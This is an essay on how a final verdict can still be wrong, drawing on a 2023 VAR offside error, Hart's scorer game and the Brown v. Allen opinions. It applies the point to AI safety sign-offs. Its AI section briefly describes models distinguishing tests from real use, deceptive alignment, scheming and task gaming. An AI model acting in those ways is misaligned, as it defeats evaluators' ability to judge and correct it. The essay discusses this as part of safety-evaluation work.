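# Finality versus Infallibility: Verdicts That Settle a Question Without Discovering the Answer

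## The difference between ending a dispute and finding the answer

Finality and infallibility are separate properties, though people often take finality as a sign of infallibility. A verdict is an official ruling on a question by someone with the authority to give it. It is final when no one within the system may overturn it. The person or body that gives it is infallible only if unable to give a wrong verdict. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew the distinction with an imaginary game in which the score is whatever the scorer says. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* recounts that he took care to distinguish this game from real law. Justice Robert Jackson made the same point about the United States Supreme Court. The distinction now matters for artificial intelligence as well, because AI companies have begun to ask outside testers as well as their own staff whether a system is safe to release,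 which depends partly on whether its goals are acceptable.

### A wrong call that stood

On 30 September 2023 Tottenham Hotspur played Liverpool in English football's Premier League. In the 35th minute, at 0–0, Liverpool's Luis Díaz put the ball in the net, but the officials on the field disallowed the goal for offside, according to the Premier League's account of the match. A video assistant referee (VAR), an official who watches replays in a separate room, then checked the call. The replay image showed that Díaz was "clearly onside", as the referees' organisation PGMOL later acknowledged in the Premier League's *PGMOL release VAR audio from Spurs v Liverpool*. But the VAR, Darren England, thought the referee had given the goal, CNN (2023) reported, so he announced "check complete", which confirmed the mistaken offside decision.

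Play restarted at once. A few seconds later the replay operator and the assistant VAR noticed the mistake, and the video team considered stopping the match but concluded that the rules did not allow it. Tottenham won 2–1. PGMOL admitted the error shortly after the final whistle and took the two video officials off their remaining matches that weekend, but the score stood.

Four things that usually agree did not agree here. The first is the fact of where Díaz's body was when his team-mate played the ball. The second is the standard of correctness, the rule or fact that makes a verdict right or wrong, whoever gives it. For offside position, that standard is Law 11 in IFAB's *Laws of the Game 2026/27* (2026), the current rulebook of the board that writes football's rules. Under Law 11, an attacker past the halfway line is offside if any part of his head, trunk or feet is closer to the opposing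 goal line than both the ball and the second-last defender, counting the goalkeeper as a defender. The third is the verdict, "offside", and the fourth is the verdict's official effect, which was no goal and a free kick to Tottenham. England's words over the radio settled the effect but did not change where Díaz had been.

A verdict is valid when it has official effect, whether or not it is correct. IFAB's rulebook uses the word in nearly this sense under the heading "Match validity", which says that a wrong decision involving the VAR does not, in principle, invalidate a match. A Liverpool supporter who shouted "onside" was right, but the shout had no official effect. If a spectator blows a whistle and it interferes with play, IFAB's *Law 5 The Referee* (2026) has the referee stop the game and drop the ball, even if the spectator judged the play correctly.

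A decision is usually valid before it is final. The flag against Díaz took effect as soon as the referee accepted it, but he could still briefly have changed his mind. Under Law 5, a referee may not change a decision about how play restarts once it has restarted, and the referee's decisions on facts connected with play, including whether a team has scored, "are final". After a restart, the referee may still revisit a case of mistaken identity or violent conduct that might deserve a sending-off, but not a disallowed goal. The decision is final only within the game. PGMOL was free to say publicly that its officials had got it wrong, and did so, but this did not change Liverpool's score.

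Infallibility is a much stronger property than being right. A referee can make every call in a match correctly and still not be infallible, because a mistake was possible. No football official is close to infallible. The Premier League has an independent Key Match Incidents panel that reviews decisions after each round of matches. The Miami Herald describes its members as three former players and coaches, one representative of the league and one of the referees' body. The Premier League reported that, over the first 20 rounds of 2024/25, the panel judged 87 per cent of on-field decisions correct before any help from video. The officials who made the other 13 per cent had the same authority. An infallible judgment also need not be final. Even if a camera could never be wrong about offside, the referee might be free to ignore it.

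A verdict can therefore fall into any of four positions:

| | Right by the standard | Wrong by the standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Final**: no one may overturn it | A good goal stands, and play has restarted | The call against Díaz after the free kick |
| **Open**: someone may still overturn it | A correct offside call while the VAR is checking it | The call against Díaz before the free kick |

The call against Díaz appears in two boxes because it became final but was still wrong. Time and procedure move a verdict from the lower row to the upper one, but they don't make a wrong verdict right, so it stays in the right-hand column.

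The BBC's *VAR errors increase* reports that video review (VAR) overturned 47 decisions in the first half of the 2025–26 season. Nearly all of these were wrong decisions that were still open to correction. A panel counted 13 VAR errors in the same months. Eleven were missed interventions, where a wrong decision became final because nobody corrected it in time. The other two were interventions that should not have happened. When a right decision is left open, a reviewer may wrongly change it. These rough figures are themselves verdicts from a panel that can err. But its members are applying the Laws of the Game, and a panel that disagreed with them would have to argue from the same Laws.

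### What the goals of an AI system are

A replay can show where a foot was, but there is no equally easy way to check the goals of a trained AI system, which are the outcomes it tends to pursue across situations, including ones where nobody has tested it.

These goals differ from the purpose that a developer writes down. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats defining a system's purpose separately from verifying that the system works as specified. The gap is narrower in a traditional program, where a programmer can often point to the line of code that makes the program select one result over another. Developers build today's general-purpose AI with deep learning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as a method in which models learn from data instead of relying on hand-written instructions. A model is a network of simple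 processing units, and each connection between units has a numerical strength called its weight. During training, the model produces an output, and if the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the model's performance. Repeating this over very large amounts of data produces a system that can write an essay or a computer program.

The code of such a system mostly specifies arithmetic on the weights. Anyone with access can print the weights, but they are a very long list of numbers, none of them labelled "goal". The training target does not settle what the system's goal is either. Suppose a company trains a customer-service model to earn high ratings. The model may come to pursue solving customers' problems or winning their approval, and as long as both bring the same ratings, training does not favour one over the other.

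Researchers can read a little of what goes on inside a language model. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model contains anything that deserves to be called a goal. They required an internal state that exists before the action starts, allows different means in different surroundings, and lasts while the action goes on. They gave a coding model prompts that listed two to four steps of a program, and found a pattern that encoded the next step in 122 of its attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier text. They took this pattern from three tokens (words or fragments of words) before the step began and fed it back into the model with a request to describe the operation. About 90 per cent of the time, the description at least partly matched what the model went on to write. Moving the pattern from a Python program into a C++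 one triggered the same operation about 87 per cent of the time.

This is good evidence that something goal-like exists in the weights and that researchers can find it, but a verdict about goals would need much more. The goals here were the next steps of tasks spelled out in the prompt. On 39 kinds of task where the model had to infer an unstated rule from examples, the same readout identified the rule only about 36 per cent of the time. Sen Sharma and colleagues also found signs that the model repeatedly recomputes its current step from the prompt, and they note that on some philosophical accounts of intention this would not count as having a goal. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that several attributions of belief may predict a system's behaviour equally well, with perhaps no "ground truth" about which is correct, and that researchers still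 disagree about which drives, if any, language models have.

People mostly judge a system's goals by its conduct, and tests show only a sample of that conduct. How well the sample represents the rest depends on how the testers chose it. *Propensity Inference* (2026) measured how 12 features of the test environment affected the behaviour of 23 language models. The features included an instruction to pursue a goal, oversight of the model's actions and the date. Where the researchers assigned one of eight goals, the effects were more alike within a family of models than between families, but they found the results otherwise hard to interpret. A tester who uses only one setting of these features therefore sees only a small part of how a model might behave. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that performance in tests before release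 does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world. It adds that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so their conduct in one may differ from their conduct in the other.

### Who gives the verdicts

Most of these verdicts are reached under a frontier safety policy, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* defines as a protocol by which a leading AI company keeps the risks of its most advanced models at an acceptable level. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates such models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the companies write the policies themselves.

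An evaluation panel is a group that judges a system's conduct or test results against a written standard. Its members may work for the developer or for an outside organisation. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains that they put questions or staged scenarios to the system and analyse the responses, sometimes to measure its abilities and sometimes to look for misconduct such as lying. The developer may then fix the system and test again, limit what the public can use it for, postpone the release or go ahead. Outside evaluators often have little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its public release. A voluntary standard for evaluators describes at least 20 as often necessary.

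In a red-team review, people or programs search for a system's harmful behaviour by trying to produce it. The people may be the developer's employees or hired specialists. Reviewers work as an attacker would, for instance by rewording a request the system has refused or splitting it into smaller steps. They give the developer a list of the failures they caused, and the developer decides which to repair and whether the system needs further safeguards before anyone else may use it.

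A safety case is a document that argues step by step, from evidence, why people can safely use a system for a particular purpose. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and makers of aircraft and cars also use it (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). The developer normally writes the safety case, and a regulator or senior decision-maker reads it. It starts with a broad claim and works down to the evidence. In Feakins and colleagues' example, the top claim is that an advanced AI system does not lead to catastrophe. One of the two dangers below it is deceptive alignment, in which a system appears to share its developers' aims but has others. The whole argument can therefore depend partly on a claim about the system's goals. Feakins and colleagues warn that a badly done safety case becomes "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a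 conclusion.

In a sign-off, an authorised person or body accepts a safety case or a test report and lets the work proceed. In safety engineering, the "risk owner" decides whether to accept the risk that remains after every precaution or spend more on reducing it. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a training method that OpenAI and Apollo Research presented as cutting the risk of scheming, roughly a model covertly pursuing its own aims, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. Somebody still has to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. Sign-off is usually for public release, though OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* extends the company's risk assessment to some models in internal use, where the worry is that a model might get around human oversight.

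In September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary document at a meeting with President Trump. According to NPR, they pledged to monitor whether their systems follow human intentions and values, and to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Alex Mallen, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that when current systems game their tasks, they are not doing so for the sake of some very long-term goal. His claim has no official standing, and no release depends on it, whether or not he is right. When a body with the authority to approve a release signs off on a system, the release goes ahead on that basis even if the body has misjudged the system's goals. By declaring those goals acceptable, it may have discovered something about them, ended the discussion, or both.

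## Hart's scorer: how a ruling can be final and still wrong

Hart invented the scorer to answer the claim that the law (or the constitution) is whatever the judges say it is. His answer appears in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, the seventh chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). A 1951 book on Charles Evans Hughes, a Chief Justice of the United States, attributed the constitutional version of the claim to Hughes, though he also wrote that judges have a duty to interpret the Constitution apart from their political views. An older version comes from Benjamin Hoadly, an eighteenth-century English bishop, who held that "whoever hath an absolute authority to interpret any written or spoken laws" is the real lawgiver, rather than the person who first wrote or spoke them. The American jurist John Chipman Gray often repeated Hoadly's remark. *Final Authority to Bind with Moral Mistakes* (Himma,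 2005) quotes Gray's conclusion that "in truth all the Law is judge-made law".

The claim is a form of what Hart calls rule-scepticism, the view that law consists of courts' decisions and predictions of them, and that talk of rules is a myth. Hart thinks the extreme version refutes itself. A court exists only because some rule gives certain people the power to decide cases. In a community that understood decisions and predictions but not rules, nothing would distinguish a judge's decision from a neighbour's opinion. So the sceptic has to accept at least the rules that make people judges.

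A more modest sceptic admits those rules but says that no rule limits what judges decide once they are in office. This sceptic points out that a supreme court has the last word on what the law is, and that saying it decided wrongly changes nobody's rights or duties. The legislature can deprive the decision of its effect, but it has to pass a statute to do so, which seems to show that calling the decision wrong achieves little by itself. Insisting that the court is final but not infallible then looks pedantic. Hart accepts these facts but rejects the conclusion, and he uses a game to show why.

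### Three versions of the game

The simplest version of the game has a scoring rule but no official scorer. The players want different results, but they mostly agree about the score because they apply the same rule to the same events. When a player honestly announces that her side has forty, she is working out how the game stands under the rule. She assumes that the others will broadly keep to the rules, but she is not describing their habits or predicting what they will say.

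The players then adopt another rule, which appoints a scorer and makes his rulings final. Players can now truly say that "the score is what the scorer says it is", since no other count affects the result. The scoring rule has not changed, however, and the scorer has a duty to apply it as best he can. The new rule only determines whose application of the scoring rule counts.

In the game of "scorer's discretion", by contrast, the scorer's word is the only scoring rule. Hart grants that people might find some amusement in the game if the scorer behaved with some regularity.

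When a player states the score in a game with an official scorer, Hart argues, she is applying the scoring rule, just as she did before there was a scorer. The scorer is applying it too. Her statement is unofficial, so if it conflicts with his, everyone ignores it in working out the result. But it would be absurd to say they ignore it because she tried to predict his ruling and failed. She may have known that he was drunk and would get it wrong, and stated the right score anyway.

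Under scorer's discretion, a spectator has no rule to apply. Nothing that happens on the field makes one score correct rather than another until the scorer rules, so she can only guess what he will say. If she says forty and he says thirty, she guessed badly and cannot claim that forty was right all the same. Hart first calls the scorer in this game both final and infallible, but then corrects himself and calls the question of infallibility meaningless here, because the scorer has nothing to get right or wrong. His immunity from error is therefore no evidence that he sees the game accurately.

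In Hart's example of a mistake, a cricket scorer records a run when the batsman has never moved. Batsmen usually score a run by running to opposite ends of the pitch. (In real cricket, umpires and scorers divide the work of judging and recording runs, but Hart's simplified version is enough here.) Suppose the visitors finished on 100 and the home side has reached the same score. The batsman taps the ball a few feet and stays where he is, and the scorer writes down 101, although nothing else in the rules gives him a run.

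With a scorer whose rulings are final, the home side has won, whereas without one the two captains would have to argue it out and might never agree. A visiting fielder who says that the scores are still level is right by the scoring rule, but the home side would still have won even if everyone at the ground agreed with him, including the scorer the next morning. The entry in the book has the same effect whether the scorer made an honest mistake, was drunk or cheated. Under scorer's discretion, the fielder can call the scorer capricious, but he cannot say that the scorer recorded a run that nobody made, because in that game a run is whatever the scorer records as one.

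### Why the last word can still be wrong

The visitors could appeal the scorer's ruling to a referee, and the referee's ruling to a league committee. But the appeals have to stop somewhere, and whoever hears the last one may also be mistaken, drunk or dishonest. Hart concludes that no system of rules can provide for correcting every breach of its rules. The players get quick, settled results, but they have to accept that some of those results will be wrong.

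An error is possible only because the scoring rule has what Hart calls "a core of settled meaning". Everybody who understands the rule knows that a batsman who stands still has not run. The scorer is not free to depart from this core, even though nobody can reverse his ruling when he does. The core is the standard of correctness for both him and the players. *Final But Not Infallible* (1998), a conference paper on judicial decisions, describes the scoring rule as giving people reasons to criticise a decision even when it is final.

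Judges are in the same position as the scorer. A new judge finds certain standards already in use, such as the rule that courts treat Acts of Parliament as law. These standards would die out if most judges stopped following them, but that doesn't mean any judge created them or may decide as he pleases.

This also answers the sceptic's point about legislation. Suppose a supreme court rules that a ban on vehicles in a park covers a child's pushchair, and the legislature passes a statute to let pushchairs in. The legislature needs the statute because the ruling has official effect. In Hart's terms, passing it concedes that the ruling is valid, but not that it is correct. Many members may vote for the statute because they think the court misread the ban.

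Prediction also fails to explain how judges decide cases. A lawyer may tell a client what the law is by predicting what the court will decide, but a judge cannot decide a case by predicting her own decision. Even the lawyer's predictions usually depend on rules. Hart compares them with the prediction that a chess player will move the bishop diagonally, which is reliable because chess players treat the rule as a standard to follow.

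### How much error a game can absorb

A game can survive some plainly bad rulings, which still count as much as the good ones. But if the scorer constantly enters runs that nobody made, or openly rejects the scoring rule, the players may stop accepting his rulings. If they go on accepting them, Hart says, they are no longer playing cricket or baseball but a game he calls "scorer's discretion".

Hart does not say how many bad rulings this takes, but he says what must be true for a rule to bind judges. They must generally comply with it, and departures must be rare. When a judge does depart from it, a large majority must regard this as wrong and deserving serious criticism, even though the decision stands.

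The difference between a fallible scorer and scorer's discretion therefore depends on how the scorer and players behave, as well as on the rulebook. Two leagues could print the same rules, but only one would still be playing the game they describe. In that league, the scorer is usually careful, and the players object when he invents a run. In the other, he invents runs every week and the players accept them.

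A sceptic might reply that judges could do the same, since finality would shield them if they agreed to ignore even the clearest statutes. Hart admits that this could happen and would transform the system, but he denies that we can infer from this what the system is like now. Similarly, people could all break their promises until nobody thought it wrong, and the rule that promises bind would cease to exist, but that possibility is a poor reason to think that no such rule exists today.

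Hart gives no test for telling the two leagues apart, and an outsider has no quick way to do it. If nobody in a league criticises the scorer, the scorer may be excellent, or the players may have given up. To find out which, the outsider would have to compare the entries in the scorebook with what happened on the field.

### Where the rule runs out

Even when a rule is faithfully followed, its words do not decide every case, and someone must choose. Hart calls this open texture, a term he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. His standard example in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* is a rule against vehicles in a park. A car, a bus and a motorcycle are clearly vehicles, but bicycles, roller skates and a child's electric toy car are less clear because they share only some of the same features. Extra rules of interpretation reduce the doubt but cannot remove it, because they use general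 words that also need interpreting.

Hart gives two reasons why nobody could write a rule with no such edge. Rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and as a result their aims are also partly unsettled. Those who banned cars from the park decided that peace and quiet mattered more than driving there. If they never thought about toy cars, they did not decide whether quiet also matters more than children's fun. An official who faces the first toy car has to weigh the two, which makes the rule's aim more definite.

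Some legal standards leave a wide range of cases unclear. A legislature may require an industry to charge a "fair rate" or provide a "safe system" of work. A rate so high that it exploits the public is clearly unfair, and one so low that nobody would run the business also defeats the purpose. Hart thinks real disputes mostly fall between such extremes. He says officials cannot treat these disputes as having one correct answer and should look for a reasonable compromise between conflicting interests.

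A scorer faces the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Suppose the rule awards a run when a batsman reaches the far line "with body or bat", and the bat slips out of his hand and slides over the line without him. The scorer can ask whether this is close enough to the plain case, in which the batsman is holding the bat. There are reasons on both sides, and his decision is in effect a choice.

A scorer's choice at the edge of a rule can still be good or bad. Shaw (2013), in *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay*, describes "Discretion", a paper Hart wrote at Harvard in 1956 that many scholars believed lost. Hart argued there that discretion is a special kind of reasoned and constrained decision, somewhere between a whim and the application of a definite rule. By that measure, a scorer who awards the run because he likes the home side has acted wrongly, even if an honest scorer might also have awarded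 it. But if he weighs the relevant similarities honestly and both rulings are defensible, a player who would have decided otherwise cannot say the scorer got the score wrong, because the case has no correct score.

Courts differ from scorers because their decisions become precedents for later courts. Once a court has ruled that a toy car is not a vehicle, a later judge who ignores the ruling may be making a legal mistake, although the first judge could reasonably have decided either way. Hart says that this gives courts a far wider law-making power than any scorer has. He says that some doubts about a constitution's most basic rules have "no answer—only answers" until a court chooses one. He welcomes the rule-sceptic on these fundamental questions, provided that the sceptic remembers how unusual such questions are.

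### Dworkin and Shiner on discretion

Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, thought this picture gave judges too much freedom. In "The Model of Rules" (1967) he separated three meanings of "discretion", which Roger Shiner reviews in *Hart on Judicial Discretion*. In the first, the official's task requires judgment, as when a lieutenant orders a sergeant to take his five most experienced men on patrol. In the second, the official's decision is final because nobody can review and reverse it. In the third, which Dworkin calls strong discretion, the relevant authority has set no standard for the decision, as when the lieutenant tells the sergeant to pick any five men he likes.

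Shiner leaves the finality sense aside, but it matters most for Hart's scorer. Suppose the lieutenant asks for the five most experienced men and adds that nobody may question the sergeant's choice. If the sergeant picks a recruit who joined last week, the recruit goes on patrol, but the sergeant has still disobeyed the order. If the order had been to take any five men, picking the recruit would not have breached it. Dworkin's categories, like Hart's game, separate having the last word from having no standard to meet.

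Hart and Dworkin disagree about hard cases. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), a New York court held that a murderer could not inherit under his victim's will. The statute listed the ways of revoking a will, and the dissenting judges thought the case was easy because none applied. Dworkin argued that lawyers and judges also appeal to principles, such as the principle that nobody may profit from his own wrong. In *Social Rules and Legal Theory*, Dworkin (1972) recalls the choice he had put to legal positivists, who hold that a commonly recognised test identifies what counts as law. They could say that principles are not law and that judges who use them are exercising discretion, or they could try to show that the test picks out the right principles. He argued that both attempts fail.

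In that paper, Dworkin says a judge has discretion when he has no duty to decide for either side. If principles bind judges as rules do, a judge may still have such a duty when no rule settles the case. Dworkin later argued, in "No Right Answer?" and elsewhere, that hard cases nearly always have a right answer. A case can be hard because people disagree about an answer that exists or because the law supports no single answer, and the two are easy to confuse. Hart claims that the law sometimes supports no single answer, but disagreement among able lawyers does not prove him right.

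Dworkin's view is compatible with the distinction between finality and infallibility. If he is right, a supreme court's final ruling can be wrong in hard cases as well as easy ones, which leaves more room for error than Hart supposed.

Shiner replies on Hart's behalf that judges do not have strong discretion. Dworkin's example works because an army has a clear chain of command, in which a lieutenant sets standards and a sergeant follows them. Precedent often works between equals. A 2005 decision of the British Columbia Court of Appeal affects what the same court may do in 2011, although neither court commands the other. Shiner adds that courts are part of the law, so it makes little sense to picture the law as an authority that has given them no orders. They have a duty to take earlier cases into account, and these cases limit their reasoning without dictating one result. For several years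 he gave students Dworkin's definitions and Hart's text and asked which kind of discretion Hart meant. The classes always split, but tended to favour the weaker kind.

Shiner is persuasive about what judges do, but his argument about hierarchy is less convincing. The scorer is part of the game and also subject to its scoring rule, so a court could likewise be part of the law and subject to it. Shiner himself allows that the rules of boxing, rather than any committee, can play the lieutenant's part for a referee. He also blames Hart for some of the trouble. Hart speaks of "gaps" in the law, and in a postscript he says that analogies and general principles delay the moment when a judge must make law but do not remove it, which comes close to strong discretion. Shiner's reply therefore shows that a judge's choice in a hard case need not be lawless, but leaves open whether there was a right answer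 for the judge to find.

### Kristan's paradox

The legal theorist Andrej Kristan attacks the distinction itself. Kristan (2016), in *V kakšnem smislu so dokončne sodne odločbe lahko pravno zmotne* (Slovenian for "In what sense can final judicial decisions be legally mistaken"), starts from two assumptions:

1. A certain final judicial decision is legally wrong.
2. It is legally correct to comply with final judicial decisions.

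It seems to follow that it is legally correct to do what is legally incorrect. Kristan compares this with Bertrand Russell's barber, who shaves all and only the people who do not shave themselves. If the barber shaves himself, then he doesn't, and if he doesn't, then he does, so nobody can define a barber this way. Kristan thinks we should likewise give up the belief that a final decision can be legally wrong.

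In *A Paradox of Hart's Fallible Finality*, Kristan considers several ways out of the paradox and concludes that none of them supports the distinction between finality and infallibility. The first is to deny that complying with final decisions is legally correct, but the theory would then apply only to primitive legal orders that have no final decisions. The second is to say that the broken rule binds judges and the duty to comply binds private individuals. Kristan answers that officials must comply too. The third is to say that compliance is correct on the whole, and incorrect only if we leave out the rule about obeying final decisions. In that case, he says, the decision is not wrong on the whole. Lawyers might prefer a fourth, which treats the problem as an ordinary conflict between two rules. Kristan replies that the duty to comply has constitutional rank, so it defeats any lower rule,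 and if the other rule is constitutional too, a court will have to settle the conflict with another final decision.

The best reply is that giving a ruling and complying with it are different acts. The scorer acted incorrectly when he recorded a run that nobody had made, and the league secretary acts correctly when she enters the home side's win in the table the next day, so no single act is both correct and incorrect. Officials also have to comply with rulings, but this doesn't help Kristan. If the scorer is also the league secretary, he breaks one duty by recording the run on Saturday and fulfils another by entering the win on Sunday.

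A harder case arises when a court orders something that the law forbids. Suppose a statute protects a historic house, and a supreme court misreads the statute and orders an official to demolish the house. The statute then forbids the same act that the court orders. Kristan can fairly say that the official should, on the whole, obey the court, but he cannot conclude that the court read the statute correctly. The duty to obey arises only after the court has decided, and it would also have arisen if the court had spared the house, so it could not help the judges choose between the two orders. If the duty to obey made either order correct, the judges would have had nothing to get right, as in the game of scorer's discretion.

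This reply removes the contradiction, but part of Kristan's point still holds. "Legally correct" can describe either the court's reading of the law or what people should do after the ruling, and people often don't distinguish the two when they call a decision wrong. The official with the demolition crew has the same legal duty even if he knows the court was wrong.

Kristan (2018), in *Another way to meet Hart's challenge*, offers a different account of criticism of final decisions. He says that courts present their decisions as agreeing with authoritative legal sources such as statutes, and that a critic challenges this presupposition rather than proving a legal error. It is hard to see how much this changes. If the critic can show that the decision does not agree with the statute, Hart would still call the court wrong, because it failed to meet a standard that it claimed to meet and did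 not set.

### Himma's argument from final authority

Kenneth Himma argues against inclusive legal positivism, the view that a legal system can make a moral requirement, such as fairness, a condition for something to count as law. His argument also raises an awkward question for Hart's example of the scorer, though he does not direct it there. He begins with the premise that if a court has final authority over whether a statute is fair, its decision binds other officials. They must enforce the statute if the court upholds it and ignore it if the court strikes it down, even if they think the court misunderstood fairness.

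Himma also draws on Hart's theory that what counts as law in a legal system depends on the tests that officials share in practice and regard as binding. He observes that officials treat even decisions they think mistaken as law. The United States Supreme Court upheld racial segregation in *Plessy v. Ferguson* in 1896 and rejected it in public schools in *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954. Himma says that the Court must have misinterpreted the constitutional guarantee of equal protection in one of these cases, yet officials treated each decision as establishing the law. Their test is therefore what the court says about fairness or equality, not fairness or equality itself. Himma thinks this would hold even if the court never made a mistake, because officials would have followed a mistaken decision if the court had made one.

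Applied to the game, the argument implies that the scorer's entry, not the scoring rule, makes the official score, whichever way he rules. A sceptic might then ask what the scoring rule is for.

Himma himself agrees with Hart that courts with final authority remain subject to standards of legal correctness. Judges must try to find the best interpretation of the constitution, and other officials may justly criticise them when they fail. A decision that fails is a mistake, but it still establishes the law. Similarly, the scorer must follow the scoring rule, and everyone else can use it to judge whether he did his job. Himma also guesses, without claiming to have evidence, that other officials would refuse to enforce a decision that the judges openly based on a coin toss. In *Criteria of Validity*, Adams argues that a legal system's tests of validity are formal rather than substantive. This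 fits the idea that a ruling gets its official effect from its source and procedure, whatever the merits of its content.

The reply saves Hart's claim that a final court can be wrong, but it leaves the sceptic with a stronger case than the cricket example suggests. A scorer's mistake changes the result of one match and doesn't bind later scorers, whereas a supreme court's mistake becomes a precedent and changes the law for everyone else until someone overrules it. So "the law is what the court says it is" is close to true as an account of what other people must go by afterwards, though it remains false as an account of how judges should decide.

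Himma allows one exception. Officials might follow a court because they think it is more likely than they are to recognise what fairness requires. They would then still be using fairness as their test and treating the court's decision as evidence of what it requires. He doubts that most officials see courts this way, because the political fights over American judicial appointments suggest that they expect decisions in hard cases to depend on who is on the bench. They comply because the legal system gives the court the last word. A cricketer may accept the scorer's entry for the same two reasons. If she trusts his sharp eyes and good view of the pitch, his entry gives her some reason to believe that the batsman ran. But if she accepts it only because his rulings are final, she learns the official score and nothing about whether the batsman ran.

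## Justice Jackson's remark and the reasons for ending review

Eight years before Hart published his example of the scorer, Justice Robert Jackson wrote of the U.S. Supreme Court that "we are infallible only because we are final". The remark comes from *Brown v. Allen* (1953), a decision about how far federal judges may re-examine convictions that state courts have already upheld. Jackson wanted less of this federal review.

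### Four prisoners and seven opinions

*Brown v. Allen* combined three cases from North Carolina, where juries had convicted four Black men of raping or murdering white victims. All four faced execution. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Brown v. Allen* (2020), a teaching guide from the federal courts' research agency, each man alleged racism in jury selection. Clyde Brown also claimed that the police had beaten a confession out of him.

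After losing in the state courts, the men asked the Supreme Court for certiorari, its permission to appeal, which takes the votes of four of the nine justices. The Court refused. They then asked federal district courts for a writ of habeas corpus, an order that frees a prisoner held unlawfully. In 1867 Congress had given federal judges the power to grant the writ to state prisoners. A habeas petition opens a new civil case, so a single federal trial judge could undo a conviction that a state's highest court had upheld.

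When a court has decided a question between two parties, other courts normally treat it as settled under the doctrine of res judicata. In *Brown* the Court held that this doctrine does not stop a federal judge from reconsidering a prisoner's constitutional claim. The judge may accept the state courts' findings of fact, unless there was a serious flaw in how they reached them, but he must decide for himself what the Constitution requires. A majority also told federal judges to give no weight to the Supreme Court's refusal to hear an appeal. Justice Felix Frankfurter explained that the justices turn cases away for many reasons unrelated to who is right.

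The prisoners still lost, by six votes to three, in a decision that produced seven opinions. The majority found no unconstitutional discrimination in the choice of jurors for Brown or for Speller, the second prisoner. The other two, both named Daniels, lost because their lawyers served the papers for a state appeal on the 61st day, one day after the deadline. Justice Hugo Black pointed out in dissent that the prosecutor was at the beach and did not return to his office for another two days. North Carolina's supreme court could have heard the appeal anyway, but it declined, so no appellate court ruled on whether officials had kept Black citizens off the jury. North Carolina executed all four men within months.

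### What Jackson meant by "infallible"

Jackson concurred in the result, agreeing that the prisoners should lose but giving his own reasons. He thought federal judges were reopening state convictions far too freely. State prisoners filed 127 habeas petitions in federal district courts in 1941 and 541 in 1952, when only 1.8 per cent of petitioners succeeded. Jackson would have treated the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a prisoner's appeal as final for that prisoner but not as a precedent for anyone else.

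Jackson's remark is the second half of a sentence that closes a paragraph about reversals. He observes that whenever one court reviews another, it reverses some of the decisions because the two courts' judges differ in outlook. A reversal, he writes, "is not proof that justice is thereby better done". He adds that a "super-Supreme Court" would overturn a substantial proportion of the Supreme Court's own reversals of state courts.

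The first half of Jackson's closing sentence denies that the Court has the last word because it never errs. The second half, "we are infallible only because we are final", is harder to interpret, since it cannot be literally true that having no superior makes a court unable to err. Jackson may have meant that the Court's errors have no official consequence. If the justices decide a case wrongly, no higher court will correct them, and everyone has to act as though they had decided it rightly. On a more radical reading, the Court cannot err because whatever it decides is correct by definition, which would make constitutional law a game of scorer's discretion. Or Jackson may have been joking ironically at his own court's expense.

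The rest of the opinion rules out the radical reading. Jackson calls it a serious wrong for a state to obtain convictions by violating the Constitution, and he says that society has no interest in keeping such convictions in force. He also complains that judges in these cases rely on "personal notions of justice instead of [...] known rules of law", which he could not do if the justices were right by definition. The super-Supreme Court alone would not rule out the radical reading, because two courts could keep reversing each other merely because their tastes differ.

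One line does sound like the sceptic whom Hart set out to answer. Jackson writes, as a criticism, that any state conviction that a majority of the Court disapproves of "thereby becomes unconstitutional". The Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees due process and equal protection against the states, seemed to him so vague that state judges could not tell what standard they had to meet. He feared that the justices were coming close to scorer's discretion in this area of law, and he objected like a player who still believed in the scoring rule.

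Jackson was most likely saying, ironically, that the Court's errors have no official consequence. Calling a court infallible is normally high praise, but his only reason for it is that nobody can overrule the Court. This reading is consistent with Hart's claim that a final ruling can be wrong. Hart, however, was answering people who infer from a court's finality that it has nothing to get wrong, while Jackson was answering people who infer from a reversal that the higher court was right.

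### The arithmetic of a second opinion

A simple calculation supports Jackson's point about reversals. Take a question with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the police beat a prisoner until he confessed. Suppose that two courts each answer such questions correctly 85 per cent of the time, and that one court's mistakes are independent of the other's. (The figure is only an illustration.) Multiplying the probabilities gives four possible outcomes:

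| First court | Second court | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 72.25% |
| Right | Wrong | 12.75% |
| Wrong | Right | 12.75% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2.25% |

The courts disagree in 25.5 per cent of cases, and the second court is right in half of those. If its answer always replaces the first court's, it corrects a wrong answer in 12.75 per cent of cases and overturns a right one in another 12.75 per cent. The system is still right 85 per cent of the time. Adding more courts of the same quality would not change that figure. A court can therefore reverse about a quarter of the decisions it reviews without improving the results.

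Even a second court that cannot improve the verdicts can show which of them to doubt. When the two courts agree, they are right about 97 per cent of the time (72.25 out of 74.5), but when they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. The 97 per cent figure assumes that the courts err independently. Agreement between real courts is weaker evidence because appeal judges usually work from the trial record, and a lie that fooled the first court may fool them too.

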